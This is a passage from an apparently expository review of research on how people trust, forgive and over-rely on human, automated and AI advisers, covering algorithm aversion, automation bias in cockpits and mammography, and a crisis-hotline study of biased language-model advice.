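Participants trusted the colleague most in all three tasks. They treated the two machines much the same, although the researchers had expected people to demand more of an AI and judge its failures more harshly. The X-ray and chemical tasks required people to judge an image, as the search for soldiers did, so the loan task's personal details cannot fully explain the preference for the colleague.

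In the X-ray and chemical tasks, the wrong recommendation reduced trust in human and machine advisers by about the same amount. In the loan task, trust was 77.7 among people who had seen the error and 81.5 among those who had not, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Rieger and colleagues called the pattern an "imperfect automation schema", because people trusted machines less than a human colleague whether or not they had seen a mistake.

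The loan result also seems too small to fit the idea that people abandon a machine once it errs. People who had seen the error estimated their adviser's reliability at 82.7%, compared with 86.4% among those who had not, a gap of less than 4 points. Clara would have estimated about 97% after ten correct recommendations and 93% after nine correct and one wrong, a similar gap. David's estimates would have differed by about 50 points. Even a small minority of people like David would have produced a larger average gap than the researchers found.

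### Why people underestimated a reliable adviser

Participants underestimated how reliable their advisers were. Their average estimate was 77% in the X-ray task and 75% in the chemical task, although the advice was right in either 90% or 100% of cases. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) gives the perfect-automation schema as a possible cause of such underestimates. But in the loan task, even people who saw no errors underestimated reliability. Their estimate was 86%, nearly 14 points too low, while people who saw one error in ten were only about 7 points too low.

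A simpler explanation is that participants could not check the advice. The researchers gave feedback on three worked examples at the start but not on the ten decisions. Someone who thought a scan was 40% bright and read a recommendation of 25% could not find out which was right, and might well have counted the disagreement against the adviser. This could also explain why estimates were higher for loans, where a recommendation to refuse someone with large debts seems sensible to most people. An adviser much better than its user at judging images will often disagree with the user, and without feedback each disagreement looks like a possible error.

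The experiments have some weaknesses as a test of forgiveness. Each lasted about ten minutes and included at most one error. The researchers also excluded 77 people who had followed the wrong recommendation exactly, about 17% of those who received it, because they could not tell inattention from excessive trust. This removed some of the most trusting people from the group that saw an error but not from the group that did not, which would make the error seem more damaging than it was. It would also distort the comparison between advisers if more people followed the bad advice from one kind than from another. The samples may also have been too small to detect a small difference in forgiveness.

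Participants' preferences changed when they imagined the adviser judging them. In every task, they were then more willing to accept at least one of the machines than the human. For the chemical task, they imagined living near the storage site. The researchers suggest that people want a colleague with broad experience when they are making a decision, and an impartial judge when they are the subject of one. A survey asking whether people "trust AI" may therefore get different answers depending on which role respondents imagine themselves in.

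### Experts, novices and the recovery of trust

In the soldier experiments, the human adviser was the previous participant, another student with no special skill. Rieger and colleagues made the adviser an experienced colleague, which they consider more realistic. Participants may therefore have compared the machine with a novice in the older experiments and with an expert in the newer ones.

Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, tested this directly with another simulated X-ray task. They told participants that their support came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The support was perfect at first, then contained errors, then was perfect again. Participants trusted the expert more than the AI and the AI more than the novice, and their estimates of reliability followed the same order. The older and newer results on initial trust are compatible, because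 people expect more of a machine than of an untrained person but less than of a specialist.

Participants' trust grew during the first period, fell when the errors came and rose again afterwards, and their behaviour followed the same course. They forgave the AI as readily as they forgave either human. *Imperfect Automation Schema*, a later glossary entry by Rieger, Manzey and colleagues, adds that trust returns slowly, over a number of correct recommendations, and stays lower for AI than for human experts throughout. On average, people responded more like Clara, who revises her estimate after each case, than like David, whose trust never recovers.

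Other studies also contradict the idea that people readily excuse human errors. In an experiment on hiring, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that people began with less trust in an automated system than in a human, and that violations of trust had a weaker effect on trust in the system. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) looked at a human technician and an AI together. When the technician made errors, people rated the technician lower on all three trust questions, but their trust in the AI did not change significantly. The experiment did not include a matching error by the AI, so it cannot show whether the technician or the AI would have lost more trust.

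### Algorithm aversion

The best-known evidence for harsher treatment of machines comes from forecasting. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) use the title term to mean choosing a human forecaster over a better statistical one. In their first study, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well MBA students had done, using application details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model, which the researchers described as sophisticated and built by thoughtful analysts, made predictions from the same details.

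Before choosing between the model and themselves, participants went into one of four groups:

1. One group made 15 forecasts and saw how accurate they were.
2. Another saw the model's forecasts for 15 students and how accurate those were.
3. Another saw both their own results and the model's.
4. The control group skipped this stage.

All participants then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's true rank. The choice applied to all ten students, so nobody could use the model for only some of them.

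People who had seen the model's forecasts had less confidence in it and chose it less often, even if they had seen it outperform the human. The pattern held across five studies, two of which asked people online to rank US states by number of departing airline passengers. In another study, the alternative to the model was an anonymous participant's forecasts, so pride in one's own work cannot explain all of the effect.

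Some loss of confidence was reasonable. The control group knew the model only from a flattering description, while people who saw its forecasts learned that it was often wrong. MBA success is hard to predict, and anyone who had expected near-perfect forecasts had good reason to trust the model less. But people who saw both sets of results should also have learned that the human made larger errors. Their reluctance to use the model is better evidence of a bias, and it is what Dietvorst and colleagues mean when they say that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake.

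Making participants choose between the model and their own forecasts can also turn a small change in belief into a large change in behaviour. Suppose someone expects to earn $5.20 with the model and $5.00 with their own forecasts. They choose the model, but if its mistakes lower their estimate of its earnings by 30 cents, they switch entirely to their own forecasts. Someone in the loan experiment whose confidence fell by the same proportion might have moved only a little further from the recommended amount. Forced choices therefore show which adviser people prefer, but not how strongly they prefer it or how much an error affected them.

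### Algorithm appreciation

Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported that people relied more on advice, as measured by the weight of advice, when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The tasks included making estimates about a picture, forecasting which songs would be popular, and forecasting who would find whom attractive, which is not an obvious strength of computers.

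This is more compatible with *Algorithm Aversion* than the titles suggest, because Dietvorst and colleagues allowed that people may trust an algorithm until they see it perform. People who held the perfect-automation schema would prefer algorithms at first and lose confidence in them after errors. The experiments by Rieger's group are harder to reconcile with either paper, because participants preferred the human expert from the start and did not penalize machines more than humans for errors.

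The preference for algorithmic advice that Logg and colleagues found weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, instead of between two outside advisers. Evidently, many people who would take an algorithm's advice over a stranger's still prefer their own judgement to both. Most of the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, and the coupon experiments with the soldier slides, had people choose between an algorithm's judgement and their own. Logg and colleagues also found that professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

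Recent work has found a preference for algorithms in some settings and none in others. In *Putting a human in the loop*, 66% of participants who had to delegate a decision chose an algorithm over another human, although they knew the two were equally accurate. They also followed the algorithm's recommendations more closely than the human's, even though the two sets of recommendations were almost always identical. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm across varied settings were about equally divided. Some moved towards the algorithm when they learned more about it, but many did not move at all.

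### Explaining the conflict

Whether the human adviser was an expert or a novice best explains the differences in initial trust, because Rieger and colleagues varied the human's expertise and held the task constant. It does not explain why Dietvorst and colleagues found that errors reduce trust in algorithms more than trust in humans. In the X-ray task, people forgave all three advisers equally, so replacing an expert with a novice would not have produced that effect.

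The kind of mistake an adviser makes may matter more than whether the adviser is a person or an algorithm. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, 2026) reports four experiments on blatant mistakes, which even someone with little expertise can confidently recognise. Participants avoided an algorithm more after a blatant mistake than after an equally large one that was harder to spot. They similarly avoided a person who made a blatant mistake. One experiment directly replicated an influential study of algorithm aversion, and its results suggest that blatant mistakes contributed to the aversion in that study.

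This supports only part of the original claim. People do rely less on a machine after it makes an obvious mistake, but they do the same with humans, so the reason need not be a special belief about machines. The reaction may even be sensible, since an adviser who gets an easy case wrong might have missed something basic, while one who gets a hard case wrong might still be the best available. In one experiment, giving participants more expertise weakened their reaction to obvious mistakes, perhaps because they could then judge the rest of the algorithm's work too.

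If algorithms make more blatant mistakes than humans do, people could abandon algorithms more often even while applying the same standard to both. A statistical model that uses only eight facts about a student may give a forecast that looks absurd to a person reading the same file, even if the model is more accurate over a hundred files. To isolate a bias against machines, researchers must therefore match the mistakes in both size and obviousness. Rieger and colleagues did so by having all three advisers make the same wrong recommendation, and found no difference in how readily people forgave them.

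Differences between questionnaires and behaviour explain some of the remaining disagreement. In the loan task, participants trusted the colleague more than either machine, but they stayed equally close to all three advisers' recommendations and rated them as equally reliable. A study that measured only trust would have reported a preference for humans that did not appear in the loan decisions. The extra trust in the colleague seems to have come from something other than expected accuracy. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes doubting an algorithm's ability from disliking the choice of an algorithm. The loan participants may also have trusted the colleague more because they thought a person would take responsibility, which they believed much less of the machines.

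The gap between attitude and action also appears in other tasks. *Transparent systems, opaque results* found a correlation of .45 between people's trust in an automated aid and how often they followed its advice, so differences in trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in compliance. The studies by Dietvorst's and Logg's groups measured choices and changes in estimates, which reflect reliance more directly than most of the evidence for an imperfect automation schema. But their results conflict on whether people prefer algorithms, so the choice of measure cannot be the only cause of the disagreement.

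People's reactions also depend on the task and the stakes. Rieger and colleagues found lower trust in all advisers for X-rays and chemicals than for loans, and suggest that the danger to health and safety made people more cautious. In an experiment by Pearson et al. (2016), 126 people chose the safest route for a military convoy while a human and an automated tool gave conflicting advice. The riskier the situation seemed to them, the more they trusted the human. In a 2025 meta-analysis of 327 studies of customers, described by Aalborg University, researchers recommend automated agents for some kinds of service and people where empathy and awareness of the situation matter. These studies don't separate the effect of high stakes from that of a belief that machines are bad at certain jobs, because medical, military and personal tasks often involve both.

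Public experience of AI has changed a great deal since the soldier experiments, and people who use imperfect software every day may no longer expect it to be perfect. But the studies' dates do not show a steady decline in expectations. Logg and colleagues reported a preference for algorithms in 2019, and Rieger's participants preferred a human expert less than two years later, before chatbots such as ChatGPT became widely used. A fair test would repeat one experiment, with the same advisers and mistakes, over several years. A more recent experiment, one of those on blatant mistakes, used a large language model in a reasoning task. After an obvious error, people avoided the model much as they avoided a person who made the same error.

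## Following an aid against other evidence in cockpits and mammography

Participants in the X-ray and chemical experiments could check a recommendation only against their own impression of an image, but pilots usually have other evidence. If a computer reports an engine fire, the engine's gauges should show signs of it too, and a pilot who shuts the engine down without looking at them ignores evidence that is easy to check. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied this kind of over-reliance in flight simulators during the 1990s and called it automation bias.

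Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, distinguishes two errors. People make a commission error when they act on a wrong prompt from an aid, either without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when a writer accepts a spell-checker's wrong correction. They make an omission error when they miss an event because the aid did not alert them to it, as when a writer overlooks a misspelling because the spell-checker did not underline it.

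### A false alarm in a simulated cockpit

In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, professional pilots flew simulated flights in a "glass cockpit", where computer displays replace most of the older dials. The automation sometimes failed to report a problem, and once it falsely reported an engine fire. Every pilot who received the false alert shut the engine down, although no other instrument showed a fire. Yet the same pilots said in interviews that they would not shut down an engine on such an alert alone, but would reduce its power to idle.

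The pilots therefore seem to have had a sound mental model of the alert but not to have acted on that model. They themselves considered reducing power the better response, and it would also have been cautious. Some caution about fire is reasonable, because ignoring a real one could be worse than losing an engine. Mosier and colleagues report that when the pilots described their decisions, they tended to "remember" other signs of fire that had not been there. The alert may have made them think they saw what they expected, or they may have filled in the evidence afterwards. Either way, pilots' accounts of how they use an aid are a poor guide to their actual use of it.

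Pilots can also do worse with wrong advice than with no aid. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on ice forming on an aircraft's wings or tail. Pilots given correct advice made more correct decisions than pilots without an aid, but those given wrong advice made fewer, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. The comparison with unaided pilots makes this better evidence of harm than the error rates from the soldier experiments, which showed only that the detector had influenced people.

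### Students with and without an aid

Skitka's report also covers a simpler experiment with 80 students, which she and her colleagues published in 1999. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half had an automated monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid might miss events or give wrong directions, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

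The aid correctly announced 88 of the task's 100 events, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong direction on the other six. The average scores were as follows.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 announced correctly | 83.0 correct | 71.9 correct |
| 6 not announced | 3.6 noticed | 5.8 noticed |
| 6 with a wrong direction | 2.1 correct | 6.0 correct |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

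The 6.0 comes from subtracting the other scores from the total. It probably reflects the scoring more than the students' skill, because students without the aid had no wrong direction from it to follow. If so, the comparison of totals slightly favours the students without the aid.

With the aid, people made about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events, but about two fewer on events it did not announce and about four fewer on events where it gave a wrong direction. They did better overall, but their total was almost the same as the 88 they would have scored by following every prompt and doing nothing else.

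Participants could have caught all six wrong prompts by checking each of the 94 prompts against the gauge or map, since every prompt showed them when and where to look. Instead, they followed an average of 3.9 of the six, and only one participant followed none. Omission errors were harder to avoid, because catching an unannounced event meant watching the gauges constantly while steering.

These students underestimated the aid, as Rieger's participants did their advisers. They estimated that it was about 81% reliable at announcing events and 82% reliable in its directions, when the true figure for each was 94%. Because they thought almost one direction in five was wrong, a belief in perfect automation cannot explain why they checked so little. They had accurate gauges on the same screen and should have checked them more often than someone who knew the true rate.

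### Belief or attention?

Mosier and Skitka's work suggests three causes of automation bias:

- **Saving effort.** People use the aid's output as a shortcut because checking takes mental work.
- **Authority.** They think the computer's judgement is better than their own.
- **Shared responsibility.** They treat the aid as a member of the team and leave part of the job to it.

If people follow an aid as an authority, they do so because of how good they believe it is, so accurate information about its errors should make them follow it less. If they follow it to save effort, the cause is mainly limited attention, and telling them the error rate may do little for someone who already knows it but is busy steering. If they follow it because they feel they share responsibility with it, the relevant belief is about whose job it is to watch the gauges, which a person can hold while knowing exactly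 how often the aid fails.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain both automation bias and complacency mainly through attention. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little because one assumes it is working. It appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not remove it. On this view, a pilot who misses an unannounced fault and a pilot who follows a false alert may have made the same mistake of no longer paying attention to the other instruments.

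Skitka tested whether people fail to check the evidence or check it and then discount it. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. They chose between the computer and the gauges 18 times, each time told how reliable each one was. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, most people followed it. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

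Skitka concluded that commission errors happen because people do not look at the other evidence. The scenarios show that people have no general preference for computers when they see both sources and know how reliable each is. But the students answering the questionnaire had no other tasks, and the experimenter had already checked both sources for them. The averages also hide differences between participants. In the aircraft scenario, one cluster leaned towards the computer and another towards the gauges.

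The reactor scenario also suggests that some commission errors may come from a preference for acting when in doubt, which has nothing to do with computers. Participants tended to follow whichever source recommended shutting the reactor down, with an average of 0.36 when it was the computer and −0.38 when it was the gauges. In the simulator experiments, the aid usually recommended an action while the gauges implied that none was needed.

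Beliefs were still somewhat correlated with errors in the student experiment. Participants who thought the aid gave more wrong directions followed fewer of them (a correlation of −.44, although Skitka's summary states the reverse). The strongest correlation, .66, was between commission errors and agreeing that the aid allowed them to "off-load responsibility". But participants answered these questions after the task, so their behaviour may have shaped their answers. For example, someone who checks the gauges will catch more wrong directions and then report that the aid gave more of them.

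The evidence that people skip checking to save effort is also mixed. Students with the aid steered no better than the others, and they did not find the task easier or report making less effort. If they saved effort by not checking, they did not notice it or use it elsewhere.

### Looking without seeing

Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an aid gave most of the students a diagnosis, which they could verify by opening readings such as tank levels and flow rates. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so the researchers could see what each student had checked. After a long run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

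Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Seven of those 18 had not opened all the readings they needed. The other 11 had opened all of them and still accepted a diagnosis that the readings contradicted. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the fault correctly.

Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading when the numbers did not fit the aid's diagnosis, while those who missed it did not. Manzey and colleagues compare this to "inattentional blindness", in which people fail to notice something they are looking straight at. On this account, the students kept checking the readings without thinking about what they saw. Another possibility is that some noticed the conflict and quickly decided to believe the aid, which would also leave viewing times unchanged. To investigate, the researchers ran a second experiment in which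 they questioned participants about the readings immediately after they had followed a wrong diagnosis. They concluded that commission errors can come from incomplete checks, inattentive checks, or deliberately discounting the evidence. Only deliberate discounting clearly involves a mistaken belief about which source to trust.

People also follow wrong advice even when they don't need to look anything up. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked 169 psychology students to decide whether images of tissue showed a fictitious disease, which required only judging whether dark or light cells were more common. Half the students saw a label from a supposed AI above each image. The label was wrong for ten images in which the cells were in a 40/60 ratio, and right for the other 50. Students who saw the labels misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten,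 compared with 0.69 for those who didn't.

The students resisted most of the wrong labels, so being able to see the evidence may have helped. But in a later experiment, people who had worked with the biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers removed it, when they could no longer defer to it or leave the work to it. The labels had apparently changed how they judged the images, and correcting their opinion of the AI would not necessarily undo that.

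### Radiologists and physicians

Radiologists also have the evidence in front of them, but need skill to interpret it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

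| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions misled all three groups, but they misled the most experienced radiologists least. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that rated an image as more suspicious than it was. The exact percentages are uncertain because the three groups had only 27 people in total.

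The inexperienced and moderately experienced radiologists would have done better by always following the AI, even though the low scores on wrong suggestions seem to show that radiologists followed it too much. These two groups also rejected about a fifth of its correct suggestions. The suggestions were right for 28 of the last 40 images, so a radiologist who always followed them would have scored 70% on that set. The percentages in the table imply that the inexperienced group scored about 62%, the moderately experienced group about 64% and the very experienced group about 71%.

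Inexperienced radiologists accepted right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, so they had the same problem as Ben, the driver who sided with the app on the wrong trips. Telling them that the AI was right 70% of the time would not have shown them which images it had got wrong. To identify those, they needed to read mammograms better or know what kinds of image the AI often got wrong. The pilots and students, by contrast, could have checked the aid against a gauge.

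Two trials from 2025 show the benefit and the risk of language-model advice for physicians. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues asked 92 physicians to decide how to manage patients in written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those who had only conventional resources.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic suggestions from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six suggestions. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, against 84.9% for those with unaltered suggestions. If all the harm fell on the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases was about 23 points lower.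 Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, but that matters less here than it would in a test of the model's own mistakes, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

The study compared good advice with bad advice, so it does not show how well the physicians would have done alone. It does show that they missed errors they had some means of catching, since they could also consult other sources. They had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, so they missed these errors despite knowing in general that a language model can be wrong.

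### Accountability and warnings

Holding people accountable for their decisions has had inconsistent effects. In the 1998 simulator study, holding pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this link only when they looked back through the data, and careful pilots may simply feel more accountable. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) made some students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and these students made fewer errors. This is better evidence that accountability can reduce errors, at least if people know what they are accountable for.

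Skitka also compared several kinds of warning, using 144 students who worked alone or in pairs on a shorter version of the flight task. The experimenters told everyone that the aid was imperfect. They then gave one of three forms of training, and participants followed these numbers of wrong directions out of six:

- **3.84** among those who learned that they could check the aid's directions
- **3.31** among those who learned that they must check them
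- **2.59** among those who also learned that people tend to over-rely on aids, what the two kinds of error are, and how to avoid them

Only the fullest explanation significantly reduced commission errors. It cut them by about a third compared with the basic training, but people still followed 43% of the wrong directions. Adding the word "Verify" to each direction had no effect, and neither did having a second crew member. None of these measures reduced omission errors.

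This partly supports Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Instructions reduced the bias, but only for prompts, where people had an obvious moment to apply what they had learned. All the participants knew that the aid made mistakes, but the useful lesson, which only one group learned, was that they themselves were likely to follow those mistakes.

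### Experiencing failures in training

People may monitor an aid more carefully once they have seen it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the aid miss faults, while the others were only told that it might fail. Those who had seen the misses later monitored the alarm function more carefully and made fewer omission errors.

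Participants who had seen the alarm stay silent during a fault did not check the aid's diagnoses any more carefully or make fewer commission errors. Three-quarters of all participants followed a wrong diagnosis when the aid eventually gave one. With so few people, Bahner and colleagues could have missed a modest improvement. But the pattern makes sense if people learned only about the failure they had seen. People who see an alarm miss a fault learn to watch the plant between alarms, but they get no practice at noticing that a diagnosis conflicts with the readings. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had become more specific.

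A related study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey from the same year also exposed some trainees to rare failures of the aid, and only 21% of its participants later followed a wrong diagnosis. The two figures come from different experiments, so the gap between them may have other causes. But according to Manzey and colleagues, people in this research who had never experienced a failure were more inclined to accept diagnoses without checking them properly. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, failures affected people more than a run of correct advice did.

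Experience could work by lowering people's opinion of the aid or by giving them a habit of checking. A lower opinion alone seems unlikely to be enough, because Skitka's students already underrated the aid. Checking can also become mechanical, as it did for the 11 students who opened every reading and still missed the conflict. Training that includes wrong diagnoses as well as missed alarms would let people practise comparing the aid's answer with the evidence, which those students failed to do.

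## Recommendations and risk flags on a crisis hotline

Descriptive advice reports a state or a risk, while prescriptive advice names an action. The false alert in the simulated cockpit was descriptive because it reported an engine fire and left the response to the pilot. A prescriptive alert would have told the pilot to shut the engine down. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested whether people follow a biased model less closely when its advice is descriptive.

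### Eight calls and five groups

Between May and December 2021, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man having a mental health emergency. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and the researchers advised them to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent. A violent patient can hurt a medical crew, but police can endanger a nonviolent patient.

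For each emergency, the researchers randomly varied between participants whether the summary described the man as Caucasian or African-American, and whether it described him as Muslim or did not mention religion.

One group worked without AI. The other four received advice from a language model that was either biased or unbiased. The biased model was much more likely to suggest police help if the man was African-American or Muslim. To create it, the researchers deliberately trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 2,000 short biased sentences, so the model's age matters little. Each participant saw advice from only one model, in one of two forms:

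- **Recommendation.** For example, "our model thinks you should call for police help".
- **Flag.** For example, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence".

A flag appeared where the version that gave recommendations would have advised calling the police, but not where it would have advised medical help. Each of the five groups had 79 to 102 clinicians and 94 to 114 non-experts.

### The effect of biased advice

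Adam and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio divides the odds in one situation by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. Suppose a clinician has a 40% chance of calling the police for a Caucasian man, or odds of 0.67 (40 divided by 60). An odds ratio of 1.54 for African-American men would raise the odds to 1.03, or a chance of about 51%.

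The first set of results compares the odds of calling the police for African-American versus Caucasian men, and for Muslim men versus men whose religion the summary did not mention.

| Advice | African-American, clinicians | African-American, non-experts | Muslim, clinicians | Muslim, non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.07 |
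| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.55 | 1.49 | 1.72 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Only the biased recommendations led to statistically significant differences, among both clinicians and non-experts. People who had no AI showed no significant bias. The researchers caution that the experiment may have missed biases in this group because the summaries stated race and religion openly instead of hinting at them through a name or a voice.

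The second set of results measures how closely participants followed the model by comparing their odds of calling the police when the model suggested it with their odds when it did not. The comparison adjusts for differences between participants and between hotline calls.

| Advice | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased recommendation | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Biased recommendation | 2.82 | 3.82 |
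| Unbiased flag | 1.57 | 1.18 |
| Biased flag | 0.87 | 0.99 |

A clinician with a 40% chance of calling the police when the biased model recommended medical help would have about a 65% chance if it recommended calling the police instead. A biased flag would leave the chance at about 37%, which is no real change. For a non-expert with the same starting point, the chance would be 72% with the recommendation to call the police and 40% with the flag.

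There is strong evidence that people followed recommendations more closely than flags, at least for the biased model, but weaker evidence that flags removed the racial disparity. Among clinicians, the odds ratio for African-American men was 1.54 with biased recommendations and 1.12 with biased flags, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap a good deal (1.06 to 2.25 and 0.76 to 1.65). A rough calculation from these intervals suggests that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in four. The corresponding difference for Muslim men is harder to explain by chance, especially among non-experts.

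### Less influence or better judgement?

Adam and colleagues conclude that flags gave people enough leeway to correct for the model's shortcomings. But people who ignored every flag would also have made unbiased decisions, so the lack of bias does not show that anyone noticed or corrected a mistake.

The non-experts seem to have made little use of flags from either model. Their odds ratios for following the advice were 1.18 with the unbiased model and 0.99 with the biased one, neither significantly different from 1. When the unbiased model gave recommendations instead, the ratio was 2.87. The flags protected people from the biased model, but they also reduced the benefit of the unbiased model's advice, if that advice was good.

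An invented example shows how much depends on the quality of the model. Suppose people working alone make the right choice on 75 of 100 calls. When a model disagrees with them, they accept 60% of its recommendations or 20% of its flags, but cannot tell which are right. If their errors and the model's are independent, they make this many correct choices on average:

| Model's accuracy | With recommendations | With flags |
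|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84 | 78 |
| 60% | 66 | 72 |

Flags lead to 6 fewer correct choices with the good model and 6 more with the bad one. In both cases, people are less influenced by the model but no better at judging individual calls. The hotline experiment cannot show which row is closer to the truth, because Adam and colleagues analysed how often participants called the police, not how often they were right to.

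Only the clinicians showed any sign of selective use. They followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent (1.57) but not the biased model's (0.87). Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model may have seemed unreasonable to them because it favoured calling the police more often. This is possible, but it does not explain why clinicians followed the same model's recommendations, which favoured calling the police just as often. The difference between the two figures is also only borderline statistically significant. A larger experiment would have to replicate it before anyone could conclude that flags help clinicians tell good advice from bad.

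### Content and tone

The two forms of advice came from the same model output, but they give participants different information. A recommendation to call the police implies that the risk is high enough to justify calling them, while a flag leaves open both how high the risk is and how much risk would justify a call.

Suppose a model flags every call with an estimated chance of violence above 20%, but a participant thinks that only a chance above 50% justifies calling the police. The participant could believe every flag and still send medical help rather than the police to most of the flagged callers. The hotline instructions narrowed this gap by telling participants to call the police if they thought the man might turn violent, but did not specify how likely violence had to be.

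The forms also differed when the model favoured medical help. One set of participants saw an explicit recommendation, while the other saw no flag. Some of those who saw no flag may have thought this meant the man was safe, and others that the model had nothing to report.

A fairer test of tone would give both groups the same information. One group could read "you should call for police help" and the other "the risk is high enough to justify police help". If the first group still followed the model more closely, the difference would come from phrasing the advice as an instruction.

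Descriptive advice can strongly influence people when it answers the same question they have to answer. Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Right, No Matter Why*, asked 300 people in the United States to rate ten statements about health from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). Participants then saw a supposed AI fact-checker's verdict and could change their ratings. In one condition, the checker reported only that a statement was likely true or likely false, without explanation, and was wrong half the time. Even so, more than half of participants moved towards its verdict. Those who accepted it had nothing further to work out, whereas hotline participants who accepted a flag still had to decide whom to send.

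### Freedom to reject the advice

The hotline recommendations were worded as the model's opinion ("our model thinks"), and participants were free to choose either service on every call. They still followed the recommendations closely enough to treat callers differently by race and religion. The freedom to reject advice is therefore not enough to stop people from following bad advice.

Adam and colleagues did not compare people who were reminded of this freedom with people who were not, so their study can't show whether a reminder helps, though it might have increased overrides. They also did not tell any group that it had to follow the model, which might have reduced overrides.

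According to MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, participants did not know which model their advice came from, or even that such models could be biased. With only eight calls each, they also had few chances to notice that the model treated some men differently. Someone who knows this little about a model may reasonably give its advice some weight, so participants were not necessarily careless to follow it, even though the outcome was discriminatory.

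### What participants believed about the model

According to MIT EECS, Adam's explanation is that being told to do something leaves little room for doubt, while a flag leaves room for a person's own interpretation. This is a claim about how people understand the output, which the experiment tested only indirectly. Adam and colleagues found that their conclusions held after they controlled for participants' race, gender and attitudes to policing. But in their article they report no measure of how accurate participants thought the model was, how much they trusted it, or whether they took its output as an order or a proposal.

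Several beliefs could produce the same results:

- **The model is more certain.** People may assume that a model would recommend the police only if it were sure, but would flag a call on weaker evidence.
- **The recommendation is procedure.** They may think that a hotline expects its staff to do what the system recommends.
- **Disagreement is risky.** Someone who sends medical help after a recommendation to call the police may expect more blame if the man turns violent than someone who sends it after a flag.

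People might also follow recommendations without holding any of these beliefs. Acting on a recommendation takes less thought than working out how to respond to a flag, so the difference could come from saving effort, as in the cockpit studies.

Researchers could tell some of these beliefs apart by asking participants, after each call, how likely the man was to become violent. If flags and recommendations raised this estimate equally but recommendations led to more calls to the police, a belief that the model was more certain would not explain the extra calls. Asking participants whom the hotline would blame for a bad outcome would test the last belief on the list. Without such questions, the experiment is good evidence that the form of advice affects behaviour, but weak evidence about mental models.

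### Status and command displays

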